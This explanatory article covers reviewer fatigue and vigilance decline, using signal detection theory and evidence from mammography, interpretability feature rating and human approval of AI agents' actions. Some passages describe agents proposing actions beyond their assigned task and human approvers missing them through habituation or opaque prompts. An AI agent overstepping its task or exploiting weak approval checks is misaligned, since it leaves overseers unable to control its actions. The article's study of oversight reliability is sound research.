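# Reviewer fatigue as a source of error in interpretability and AI oversight

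## What a human inspection measures and how it goes wrong

Reviewer fatigue is the tiredness that builds up in a person who inspects and judges many items in a row. People also use the term loosely for errors they attribute to that tiredness. Research on the problem goes back to 1943, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He had observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Their detections fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, 2025). Psychologists call this kind of decline over time on a task a vigilance decrement.

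The worry about reviewer fatigue now extends to people who label data for AI systems, judge whether a component inside a model has a clear meaning, or approve what an AI system is about to do. The evidence conflicts. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), the largest mammography study of the question, found fewer false alarms and no significant fall in cancers detected as readers worked without a break. To weigh the conflicting evidence, it helps to know what an inspection measures.

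### Three inspection tasks

A reviewer inspects items and gives a verdict, and a target is what the reviewer is meant to find. For a mammogram reader, the target is a cancer. The reader looks at X-ray images of one woman's breasts, typically for about 36 seconds, and decides whether to recall her for further tests. In the English screening programme that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues studied, two specialists read each woman's images independently. About 1% of the 1,069,566 women in the study had a cancer that was found at screening or within the next three years.

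A feature rater reads a description of what some component of a language model responds to, then judges whether particular passages fit it. Depending on the question, the rater may be looking for a passage that activates the component or an example that contradicts the description.

The third reviewer approves or denies the actions of an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out a series of steps with software tools. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks permission to run shell commands, edit files or read files outside the folder it started in. The target is an action that the user should refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 34 people without a software background approve or deny each of 18 actions in a simulated day of errands and travel.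 Seven of the 18 went beyond what the assigned task required, so the prevalence (the share of inspected items that are targets) was 39%, surely far higher than in everyday use of an agent.

### What a feature and an explanation are

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its output from them. A feature is a direction or unit within those activations that becomes active on some inputs and that researchers think stands for something, such as the colour blue or a harmful request. Researchers apply the term loosely to single neurons, directions, nodes in a circuit and, most commonly now, entries in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, 2026). A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active entries at a time. Researchers turned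 to these dictionaries largely because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds the causal condition that turning a feature up or down should change the model's behaviour in the matching way, which a rater cannot check by reading passages alone.

An explanation is a short description of what a feature responds to. In the standard procedure, as described in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025), researchers collect texts that activate the feature, have a language model write an explanation from them, and test whether another language model can use the explanation to predict activation on new text. Using a model as the judge is called automated scoring. The collected texts show where the feature is active but leave out relevant texts on which it does not activate. Tian and colleagues set out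 to measure this omission.

### Why human verdicts count as evidence

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, often use human judgments to check whether an automated scorer can be trusted. For *C²R* (2026), three annotators made 450 activation predictions each. The language model GPT-5-mini agreed with them 97.3% of the time, which the paper takes as confirmation that the model can stand in for people. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated 40 features without seeing the system's scores, and their pass-or-fail verdicts matched the system's on 38 and 37 of them. Both papers judge the scorer by its agreement with humans, so human errors make the evidence for the scorer less reliable. The agreement rate also depends on how many passages activate a feature, because when few do, two judges who almost always answer "no" will almost always agree.

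Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing a flexible agent requires a person to judge its actions while it runs, because nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions it might take. They also point to the EU AI Act, which makes effective human oversight a primary means of reducing risk. An approval is supposed to show that a person looked at an action and found it acceptable, but it shows this only if that person would have refused a bad one. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that current tools make this likely, because the approver has to keep track of the agent's plan, earlier steps and present state all at once.

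### Hits, false alarms and the two numbers behind them

Every verdict has one of four outcomes. If the item is a target, reporting it is a hit and letting it pass is a miss. If it is not a target, reporting it is a false alarm and letting it pass is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of targets the reviewer reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets the reviewer reports. These two rates also determine the rates of misses and correct rejections.

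Neither rate alone measures how good the reviewer is. A mammogram reader who recalled every woman would have a perfect hit rate. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell targets from non-targets from the readiness to report. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas. In this theory, each item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence, or degree of suspicion. Targets produce more evidence on average, but the amount varies for both kinds of item, and the two bell-shaped distributions overlap. The reviewer reports an item when the evidence exceeds some threshold.

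Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, in standard deviations. The threshold, written c, is measured from the point halfway between them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left. The point is measured in standard deviations above or below the mean, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.10) is about −1.28.

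The formulas follow from the picture if zero is the halfway point between the two means, so that targets centre on d′/2 and non-targets on −d′/2. The hit rate is the share of the target distribution above c, which gives z(hit rate) = d′/2 − c. Likewise, z(false-alarm rate) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves d′, and adding them leaves −2c. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to report. Some papers drop the minus sign from the formula for c, which reverses that reading.

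Yan's participants blocked 59.6% of the actions that overstepped the task and allowed 94.1% of the required ones. If a block counts as reporting an overstep, the hit rate is about 0.60 and the false-alarm rate about 0.06. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of roughly 1.8 and a bias (c) of roughly 0.66, though both are approximate because they come from group averages. The participants could tell the two kinds of action apart fairly well but leaned towards approval.

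The method assumes that both distributions are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov note that researchers can test this with graded ratings but not with plain yes-or-no verdicts. If the widths differ, a change in the threshold alone will change d′, and a fatigue study may report a loss of ability that never happened. Small samples are also a problem because they can produce a false-alarm rate of zero, which has no finite z. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), the combined predictions of five medical experts missed three of 15 passages that activated a feature and raised no false alarm on the 15 that did not. A common correction counts half a false alarm, which gives a rate of 0.5/15 and a d′ of about 2.7, but this figure depends heavily on the correction. Forced choices avoid the threshold. When people must pick which of two texts activates a feature, as in *SAEExplainer* (2026),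 the share of correct picks reflects discrimination alone, provided they do not favour one position.

"Sensitivity" means different things in different fields. In medicine, it is the hit rate, while "specificity" is one minus the false-alarm rate. In psychology, sensitivity is d′. Tian and colleagues use it for the probability that a feature activates on texts similar to its known examples, which is a property of the feature and involves no reviewer. When only a reviewer's threshold moves, the hit rate changes but d′ does not, so a radiologist and a psychologist could disagree about whether sensitivity changed. The terms "hit rate" and "discrimination" avoid this ambiguity.

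### How accuracy can rise while more targets slip through

A reviewer with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10 has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.12, and a c of about 0.22. If the reviewer becomes more reluctant to report, so that c rises to 0.60 while discrimination (d′) stays the same, the hit rate falls to about 0.68 and the false-alarm rate to about 0.05.

The table applies these rates to 10,000 items at 1% prevalence, so 100 are targets. It adds two other ways to reach the same hit rate. In one, the reviewer becomes worse at telling targets from non-targets while the threshold stays fixed. In the other, the reviewer has lapses, passing 15% of items without taking them in.

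| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Targets missed | False alarms | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start (d′ 2.12, c 0.22) | 0.80 | 0.10 | 20 | 990 | 89.9% |
| Stricter threshold (d′ 2.12, c 0.60) | 0.68 | 0.048 | 32 | 478 | 94.9% |
| Weaker discrimination (d′ 1.36, c 0.22) | 0.68 | 0.18 | 32 | 1,818 | 81.5% |
| Lapses on 15% of items | 0.68 | 0.085 | 32 | 842 | 91.3% |

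The stricter threshold raises overall accuracy from about 90% to 95% but increases missed targets by more than half. Non-targets outnumber targets 99 to 1, so the 512 false alarms avoided affect accuracy far more than the 12 extra misses. A reviewer who cleared every item without reading it would be 99% accurate. Someone who sees only the accuracy figure therefore can't tell that the stricter threshold reduced false alarms but increased misses. Whether that change is bad depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A screening programme may well accept a few more misses to spare hundreds of healthy women a recall.

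The hit rate doesn't identify the cause either, since it is 0.68 in each of the last three rows. The false-alarm rate distinguishes them. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) criticises vigilance research because many classic tasks produce almost no false alarms even at the start, so the rate has no room to fall and a stricter threshold looks the same as weaker discrimination. Lapses make the cause even harder to identify. For the last row, the formulas give a d′ of 1.84 and a c of 0.45, as if the reviewer had become both less able to discriminate and more reluctant to flag items, although the reviewer judged the items they did take in just as before. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) makes the same point about observers who stop attending for part of a watch.

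### Fatigue, time on task and drift

Fatigue is a state of the reviewer, and a verdict is at best indirect evidence of it. Hemmerich and colleagues similarly treat vigilance as an inner state, distinct from the detections and response times from which researchers infer it.

Studies usually measure time on task, meaning the minutes worked or items inspected since the last break. This measure depends on what counts as a break. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted the women whose images a reader had examined since the last gap of at least 20 minutes with no decision entered, then repeated the analysis with gaps ranging from 10 minutes to eight hours. A gap in a log may be a rest or other work. Time on task is also an imperfect measure of fatigue because a reader who slept badly can be tired at the first case, while another is still fresh at the hundredth.

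Records of verdicts can show drift, which is any change over time in how a reviewer judges, whatever the cause. Drift can be an improvement. Klein and Feltmate describe an exchange at a 1961 symposium on vigilance, where a participant reported that practice from one day to the next had raised correct detections and lowered false ones. The psychologist Donald Broadbent explained that this meant better discrimination and could not be a change of threshold alone. Changed expectations and a heavier workload can also alter the verdicts of a reviewer who is not tired.

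The three are easily confused in agent approvals. Companies speak of "approval fatigue", but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term to describe habituation, in which users get used to the prompts and start approving without scrutiny. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make permission decisions, holds that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. Sometimes the prompt gives users too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Even a well-rested user who sees only the command has almost no way to tell a safe script from a harmful one. Yan's participants spent an average of 142 seconds in total on 18 decisions and let through about 40% of the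 actions they should have stopped. Tiredness from so short a session can hardly explain that error rate.

### Why misses stay hidden

Someone usually follows up a reported item, so false alarms tend to be discovered. Further tests clear a healthy woman who was wrongly flagged, and a user who blocks a necessary action soon finds the task unfinished. A missed target looks the same as a correct rejection in the reviewer's record, so only another check or later harm will reveal it.

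In mammography, later symptoms can reveal cancers that readers missed, though this can take years. Screening found 8,761 cancers among the women Taylor-Phillips and colleagues studied, and symptoms revealed another 2,046 within three years. Some of those may have grown after the screen, so the number is not an exact count of misses. An earlier Norwegian study of 610,104 women left out the cancers that screening had missed, so it could report how many cancers readers found but not what share.

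The reference standard is whatever an investigator treats as the truth when counting errors, and its quality varies by task. A computer can check whether a feature activates on a passage, so a rater's wrong prediction can be detected immediately. There is no such check for whether an explanation is plausible, so investigators have to rely on other people's opinions. For agent actions, the standard can be open to dispute. Yan counted a call to the airport to confirm a flight as overreach because the task had not asked for one, but 30 of the 34 participants approved it, and some of them may have wanted the call made. The participants' hit rate would be about 0.68 without that action.

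Investigators can also measure misses by planting items themselves. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite an undercover operation in which airport baggage screeners failed to detect over 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives. The screeners had passed those bags like any others, and the testers could identify the misses because they knew what was inside.

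## Deciding which kind of decline to expect

Planted targets can show that a reviewer's hit rate has fallen during a session, but not why, and the remedy depends on the cause. A reviewer who can no longer tell targets from non-targets probably needs a rest, while one who has become too reluctant to report may only need a reminder of what counts as a target. Psychologists have argued about the cause since the early 1960s, and their experiments also give some idea of which tasks will produce a decline.

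### Mackworth's clock test

Mackworth studied the working conditions of radar operators and then reproduced them in a laboratory. Hemmerich and colleagues describe the clock hand in his test as a fine line that he projected onto a white background in monotonous surroundings. It moved in regular steps between the double jumps.

After finding the decline, Mackworth looked for ways to prevent it. Klein and Feltmate report that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate it, but that urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect.

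H. M. Jenkins found in 1958 that much shorter interruptions also worked. His observers watched for double steps on a similar dial while pressing a button whenever a light flashed. Without interruptions, they detected fewer double steps and reacted more slowly to the light as the session went on. A 30-second pause every five minutes greatly reduced both effects. On average, observers were best at both detecting double steps and avoiding false reports when they were reacting quickly to the light. A lower threshold for reporting would have increased both detections and false reports, so something other than the threshold must have been changing too.

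### The dispute over discrimination

A falling hit rate can be explained by worse discrimination, a higher threshold or more frequent lapses. According to Klein and Feltmate's history, three papers in 1963 each supported a different one of these explanations.

Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory tested observers with sounds and lights and concluded that the threshold rose while discrimination held steady. But the hit rate in their study did not fall, so they had no vigilance decrement to explain. J. F. Mackworth and M. M. Taylor had observers watch a clock hand that moved smoothly and occasionally paused. They found that d′ fell, even when observers made forced choices, which the threshold does not affect. H. J. Jerison and R. M. Pickett suggested that observers were deciding, moment by moment, whether to attend to the display.

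Broadbent and Gregory tried again in 1965 with flashes every 3.5 seconds, some slightly brighter than the rest, and again found no fall in d′. They proposed that discrimination suffers only when a task requires difficult sensory adjustments. Klein and Feltmate think this very unlikely, because Mackworth and Taylor had found a fall in both easy and hard versions of their task, and Broadbent and Gregory's tasks were moderately difficult.

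The speed of the task looked like a better explanation. In a 1965 experiment by J. F. Mackworth, people watched for brighter flashes among dimmer ones, and d′ fell when the dimmer flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. In 1979, Raja Parasuraman found that the kind of task mattered too. In a simultaneous task, everything the observer needs for the judgement is present at once. In a successive task, the observer must compare each item with a remembered standard. His simultaneous task was to listen for a tone inside a burst of noise, and his successive task was to listen for a tone slightly louder than usual. Sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute. Hits and false alarms declined in all four combinations, as they would with a rising threshold, but d′ declined only in the successive task at the faster rate.

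A 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues then made the loss of discrimination look far more general. They found a loss in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, including many that did not fit Parasuraman's rule. The average loss was 0.71, in units of the unexplained variation in scores. They concluded that observers become less able to tell targets from non-targets in a wide range of tasks.

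David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek disputed that conclusion in 2016, with the objection about scarce false alarms that Skinner and Giesbrecht also raise. An observer with a d′ of 3.0 might report 75% of targets and 1% of non-targets. If the hit rate then falls to 50% only because the observer's threshold rises, the false-alarm rate should drop to about 0.13%. In a block of 100 non-targets, this observer will most likely raise no false alarms. An investigator who replaces the zero with 1% to get a finite z will calculate a d′ of 2.33 and report a loss of sensitivity that did not occur.

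Thomson and colleagues tested the argument by asking people to report target words, which named four-legged animals. One group also saw lures, words for creatures without four legs, which were as common as the targets and easy to report by mistake. When the researchers counted every response, discrimination seemed to fall. When they compared only targets with lures, the threshold still rose but discrimination no longer fell.

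Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of the research and theoretical underpinnings*, replied that the experiment was unsuited to separating the two changes. Klein and Feltmate agree with Fraulini and colleagues that Thomson and colleagues passed over much of the earlier literature. They conclude that a measured loss of discrimination can be an artefact, either of very low false-alarm rates or of lapses and guesses, but that nobody has shown it to be one in every task. They want researchers to repeat Parasuraman and See's sorting of tasks by type, using methods that rule out false losses.

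### How lapses imitate a loss of ability

Lapses are hard to detect because they change both rates at once. Take again the reviewer who starts with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, and so with a d′ of 2.12 and a c of 0.22. Later in the session the reviewer answers "no" to 10% of items without taking them in, and judges the other 90% exactly as before. The hit rate becomes 0.9 × 0.80, or 0.72, and the false-alarm rate becomes 0.9 × 0.10, or 0.09. Then

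d′ = z(0.72) − z(0.09) = 0.58 + 1.34 = 1.92

c = −½ (0.58 − 1.34) = 0.38

Another reviewer who never lapsed, but whose discrimination and threshold really had changed to those values, would produce the same two rates, so the rates alone are not enough to distinguish the two reviewers.

Very obvious targets can distinguish a decline in discrimination from lapses. Suppose these targets are 4 standard deviations above the average non-target, compared with 2.12 for ordinary targets. At the start of the session, the reviewer would report more than 99% of them. A reviewer whose discrimination has declined would still report about 99%, because the evidence is far above the threshold even with some added noise. A reviewer with lapses would report only about 90%, because a target that the reviewer has not taken in is missed however obvious it is.

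### What graded targets show

Psychologists apply this idea by varying the strength of the signal from item to item and plotting how often people say "yes" at each strength, which gives a psychometric curve, usually S-shaped. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, explain how to read it. A higher threshold shifts the curve sideways, because people need a stronger signal before they say "yes". Worse discrimination flattens it. Lapses lower its ceiling if people answer "no" during them, and raise its floor if they sometimes guess "yes".

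Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani introduced the method to vigilance research in 2021. They compared the first and last blocks of a visual task for 99 young adults and found all three changes: a higher threshold, worse discrimination and more lapses. Later studies have confirmed the higher threshold and the increase in lapses, but have mostly not found worse discrimination.

*Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* (Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez, 2023) reanalysed data from 553 people who had watched for an arrow slightly out of its usual position. An earlier analysis of a large set of results from this task did not model lapses and found a highly significant fall in discrimination. When the researchers fitted psychometric curves, the evidence pointed instead to a higher threshold and more lapses. Román-Caballero and colleagues suggest that McCarley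 and Yamani's participants may have done worse because they had to keep a standard in memory, and the memory became less precise. This would be a real loss of discrimination, though not of eyesight, and keeping a reference example on screen might prevent it.

*Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate* (Gyles, McCarley and Yamani, 2023) reports two online experiments in which 102 and 192 people judged whether the gap between two marks exceeded a set size. As the task went on, their threshold for answering "yes" rose, they lapsed more often, and they guessed "yes" less often during lapses. The data gave no strong evidence for or against a change in discrimination. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered replication, likewise attributes most of the decline to changes in the threshold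 and lapses.

The largest test of the gap task also used the conditions least favourable to stable discrimination. For *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (2026), McCarley, Gyles and colleagues had 356 people judge gaps embedded in moving visual noise at a forced pace of 40 a minute, conditions chosen to encourage a loss of discrimination. Their model comparison gave decisive evidence against such a loss. They also reanalysed an earlier study that had reported a loss and traced that result to a badly specified model.

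McCarley and Yamani took part in most of this work, so the studies are not fully independent of one another. However, Román-Caballero's group in Spain reached a similar result with a different task, and so did Skinner, Cook and colleagues in California, in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (2026). For simple visual judgements, it is therefore safest to expect reviewers to become more reluctant to report and to lapse more often, but to judge the items they do take in about as well as before.

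### Overload and underload

Overload, or resource-depletion, theories hold that watching for targets is hard work that uses up a limited mental capacity, which returns only with rest. People do find these tasks demanding. The 180 participants whose data Gyles and colleagues analysed rated the mental effort of a 12-minute session at about 80 out of 100. These theories also explain why Parasuraman found a loss of discrimination in the fast task that relied on memory but not in the easier ones. In a 1983 experiment with blurred digits, discrimination began to fall within five minutes, which makes sense if people use up capacity faster on hard material.

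Underload theories hold that people keep their capacity for attention but stop giving all of it to the task, because the task is dull, staying focused takes effort, and other thoughts become more attractive. This more easily explains why Mackworth's telephone call helped, since a call interrupts the monotony but provides little rest. In *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025) gave 310 students a 10-minute online task and stopped them 15 times to ask how far their attention was on it. Between the first and last thirds of the session, ratings of mind wandering rose by 26% and a measure of accuracy fell by 7%. Students whose mind wandering increased more also tended to show larger falls in accuracy, with a correlation of about −0.48 between the two changes. The correlation can't show which change caused the other, and people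 may let their minds wander because they are already tired.

The two kinds of theory differ in what they predict for the person planning a session:

| | Overload | Underload |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks | Rest restores performance, and a distracting break helps less | Any interruption that brings attention back to the task can help |
| A harder task | A steeper decline | No single prediction: difficulty may hold attention, but drifting costs more |
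| Feedback | Better performance throughout, with the same decline | Better performance and a shallower decline |

Evidence on task difficulty has not settled which kind of decline to expect. Students in Schwartzman's study who found the task hard reported a smaller rise in mind wandering than those who found it easier, as an underload theory might predict, but their accuracy declined just as much.

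Feedback is a clearer test because it gives people a reason to concentrate without giving them any rest. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) tested it in three experiments in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*. Participants watched for a zero among normal and backward letter Ds. Characters appeared about once per second for 40 milliseconds each, and one in six was a zero. Everyone paused for ten seconds after every 90 characters. During the pause, the feedback group saw a score for the last block (hit rate minus false-alarm rate), while the others saw only a countdown. Both groups paused for the same length of time, so extra rest could not explain any difference in their decline.

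In the first experiment, with 595 students and a nine-minute task, d′ fell by about 0.17 per block without feedback and 0.03 with it. Part of this difference came from an early improvement in the feedback group. When the researchers left out the first block, the benefit was smaller but still significant. The second experiment, with 99 students, doubled the length of the task. In the paper's model, d′ fell by roughly 0.12 per block without feedback and 0.06 with it. The smaller declines with feedback in both experiments favour underload as the explanation.

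The third experiment, with 281 students at a more selective university, found no benefit from feedback. Performance declined by similar amounts whether students received feedback throughout, for the first half only, or never. Robison and colleagues then compared reasoning-test scores. The third group had scored much higher than the first, and in the combined data feedback helped low scorers most and the highest scorers hardly at all. The students' higher reasoning scores are therefore a plausible explanation for the lack of benefit, but an unproven one, because the analysis was unplanned and the groups also differed in place and time. Feedback may do little to keep skilled reviewers alert.

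Because all the targets were equally hard to see, Robison and colleagues could not separate lapses from worse discrimination. Feedback may have preserved d′ just by preventing lapses. An overload theorist could also argue that feedback led people to devote more of a shrinking capacity to the task. The experiments weaken the simplest version of the overload theory, in which capacity runs down at the same rate regardless of feedback, but they don't rule out every version.

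People may start a session expecting more targets than there are, report too many, and adjust as they learn how rare targets are. This is the most natural explanation of a rising threshold, and it belongs to neither kind of theory. A. Craig found support for it in a 1978 analysis of 30 published studies. The adjustment would lower the hit rate without any tiredness or boredom, so a break would not reverse it. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, conclude that no single theory accounts for the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate also expect several causes to operate at once, in proportions that vary with the task.

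### Task properties that favour a decline

In 1971, Broadbent proposed a rule of thumb. He expected d′ to fall when items come quickly or a brief signal appears at an unexpected moment, and the threshold to rise when signals are brief but items come slowly. He expected no fall in detections when the signal stays in view until the observer responds. Later work has complicated the first two predictions, because thresholds also rise in fast tasks and lapses may explain the loss of d′. But the distinction between brief and lasting signals matters a great deal for reviewing.

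A lapse of attention does more harm when the signal is brief or the pace is forced. At 40 items a minute, someone whose attention drifts for six seconds misses four items and cannot go back to them. A mammogram reader, a feature rater or a person approving an agent's action usually has the item on screen until they decide, so they can look again after a lapse. Time pressure from a quota or a waiting agent can bring back some of the same risk by tempting them to answer without looking again.

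Parasuraman's results and Román-Caballero and colleagues' explanation both suggest that discrimination is also more likely to decline when people must compare items with a standard held in memory. Raters have to do this when they must recall a long rubric, but not when the feature's explanation appears beside each passage.

### Judgements about symbols

Most of these experiments used sensory judgements, such as whether a flash was brighter or a gap wider, whereas reading a model's output depends on what the symbols mean. Researchers call tasks that depend on meaning cognitive vigilance tasks, and results with them have been inconsistent. In 1984 Joel Warm and colleagues showed people pairs of digits. Detections fell over time when the target was any pair differing by no more than one, but rose when the digits also had to add up to between 4 and 14. Later researchers failed to reproduce the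 rise. In a 2019 experiment with digit pairs, in which at most 2% of items were targets, hit rates fell by about 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the next six.

See's meta-analysis suggests that speed also matters. For symbolic tasks with all the information in view, the predicted loss of discrimination rose from near zero at the slowest rates to about 0.5 at the fastest. The slow tasks of this type are the closest match to reading a passage beside an explanation, but they made up only one of the 138 conditions, so there is very little evidence for the near-zero estimate.

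Gyles and colleagues argue that some of the disagreement comes from unsuitable tasks. Two digits either differ by one or they don't, so a person who gets it wrong has probably slipped or guessed, and the bell-shaped distributions on which d′ is based do not describe such errors. Other supposedly symbolic tasks used crowded or blurred characters and may have tested eyesight instead. To avoid both problems, the researchers showed people four three-digit numbers at a time and asked whether the set came from normal or malicious network traffic. Normal readings averaged 490 and malicious ones 510, with a standard deviation of 20, so the two overlapped and people had to estimate an average. A new set appeared every 1.5 seconds for 12 minutes, and one in five was malicious.

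The hit rate fell by about one percentage point between the first and last four minutes, a change small enough to be chance, and the false-alarm rate fell by slightly less. The estimated lapse rate rose from about 5% to 7%, but people also became more accurate at estimating the averages, which partly offset the extra lapses. They may have improved through practice or by taking in more of the four numbers. The gain in accuracy was less certain than the rise in lapses, because the evidence for it largely disappeared when the researchers compared the two halves of the session instead.

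The threshold stayed where it was, unlike in nearly all the sensory studies. Gyles and colleagues think this is because the instructions told participants that normal values were generally below 500 and malicious ones above it. A number is easy to remember exactly, whereas a remembered brightness or width can shift without the observer noticing. Reviewers of model outputs rarely have such a clear rule, but written criteria with worked examples may keep their thresholds somewhat steadier.

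These experiments used digits, letters and single words, and most lasted under half an hour. Someone judging whether an answer is wrong, or whether a passage fits an explanation, reads at their own pace and may continue for hours. More frequent lapses are the problem most likely to carry over to this work, because they appeared in the number task as well as the sensory ones. A rising threshold is more likely when the criteria are vague. The experiments give less reason to expect readers to lose the ability to judge a passage they have actually read.

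## Choosing session length and breaks

Breast screening provides the best evidence on whether the laboratory findings hold for people who read at their own pace for hours. Screening programmes record the time of every verdict, follow-up tests show which of the recalled women have cancer, and the largest studies cover millions of readings. The question matters in practice because rules already limit continuous work in similar jobs. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite British guidance that calls for a break every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening, and a European regulation that calls for one every 20 to 30 minutes in baggage screening. European guidelines of 2006 warned that mammogram readers' performance deteriorates after 30 to 40 minutes. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, point out that this advice rested mainly on expert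 opinion.

### The CO-OPS trial

English screening centres arrange mammograms in batches, and two readers normally read each batch in the same order. If readers tire, both will do worst on the same mammograms, those at the end of the batch. In *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014) planned a trial in which the second reader would start from the other end. A cancer near the end of one reader's batch would then be near the start of the other's. If only the fresher reader spotted it, a third reader or a panel would decide whether to recall the woman. The researchers hoped to find one extra cancer for every 2,000 women.

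Software randomly assigned each batch to one of four arrangements: both readers worked forwards, both worked backwards, only the first worked backwards, or only the second did. The arrangement with both working backwards was meant to keep readers from guessing their group, since a reader working backwards could not tell the other reader's direction.

*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reported results for 1,194,147 women at 46 centres. Screening found cancer in 0.88% of women when the two readers worked in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they worked in the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, which excluded the hoped-for gain of 0.05. Recall rates and rates of disagreement between readers were also nearly identical. Working in opposite orders showed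 no benefit for the first and last five cases of a batch, where any difference in alertness should have been greatest, or for batches that both readers took second or later in the day.

This is weaker evidence against fatigue than it looks, because each reader catches many of the cancers the other misses when tired. Suppose each reader misses 20% of cancers in the first half of a batch and 40% in the second half, and that their misses are otherwise independent. If they read in the same order, together they miss 4% of the cancers in the first half and 16% in the second, an average of 10%. If they read in opposite orders, together they miss 8% throughout. So even if fatigue doubled each reader's miss rate, the opposite-order group would detect only an additional 2% of the cancers. With about 10 cancers per 1,000 women, that is one extra cancer detected per 5,000 women, or 0.02 percentage points,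 which is well within the trial's confidence interval.

Individual readers' verdicts are a more direct test. In an unplanned analysis, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues compared the first reader's results across positions in the batch. The odds of finding a cancer were almost the same at the fortieth case as at the first (odds ratio 0.995, confidence interval 0.938 to 1.055, adjusted for the women's age and screening history), but the recall rate fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. Reading forty cases takes 20 to 30 minutes, about as long as most of the declines seen in laboratory studies take to develop. However, the median batch had only 35 cases, and many readers went straight on to the next batch.

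### Two hundred cases without a break

For the 2024 analysis, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues combined the batches that a reader had examined without a break, so they could follow readers through as many as 200 cases. Most readers took more than two hours to examine that many. Readers recalled 4.66% of women at the start of a session, 3.69% at the hundredth case and 3.24% at the two-hundredth. Their average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 61 and then to 55. Neither the number of cancers readers found nor their hit rate changed significantly. Their discrimination (d′) stayed roughly the same, while their threshold for recall rose.

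Differences between the women, such as more suspicious images early in a batch, could not explain the fall in recalls. In the reverse-order design, the women who came first for one reader came last for the other, and both readers recalled fewer women as they went on. The researchers also compared sessions of similar minimum length and found the same fall in each comparison. They did this because quick readers who recall few women might also work the longest sessions, and so make up most of the data at high positions.

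Readers chose when to stop, which creates a bias that is harder to remove. A reader who felt tired at case 60 could go home or take a coffee break, so the verdicts at case 200 come from sessions in which the reader felt able to continue. The results therefore show how people perform when they can stop at will, and are much less informative about someone who must finish a fixed quota.

### The Norwegian batches

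The Norwegian study covers more readings but has weaker safeguards. Backmann and colleagues analysed 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists between 2012 and 2018, and treated a batch as over when a reader entered no score for 15 minutes. Norwegian readers score each breast from 1 to 5 for suspicion. If either breast scores 2 or more, readers discuss the case and decide whether to recall the woman. A false alarm in this study is therefore a score of 2 or more for a healthy woman, and many of these women never hear about the score.

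The hit and false-alarm rates below come from the study's statistical model, which adjusts for time of day, weekday and differences between radiologists. The last two columns show d′ and c, calculated from those rates.

| Position in batch | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Discrimination (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 60 | 87.7% | 4.8% | 2.82 | 0.25 |
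| 150 | 85.9% | 4.1% | 2.82 | 0.33 |
| 300 | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

The hit rate fell by about six percentage points over the 290 cases, almost entirely because the threshold rose. If d′ had stayed at 2.83 while the threshold, c, rose to 0.46, the hit rate would still have dropped to about 83%. Lapses alone cannot explain the pattern, because they would reduce hits and false alarms in the same proportion, whereas false alarms fell by 38% and hits by only 7%.

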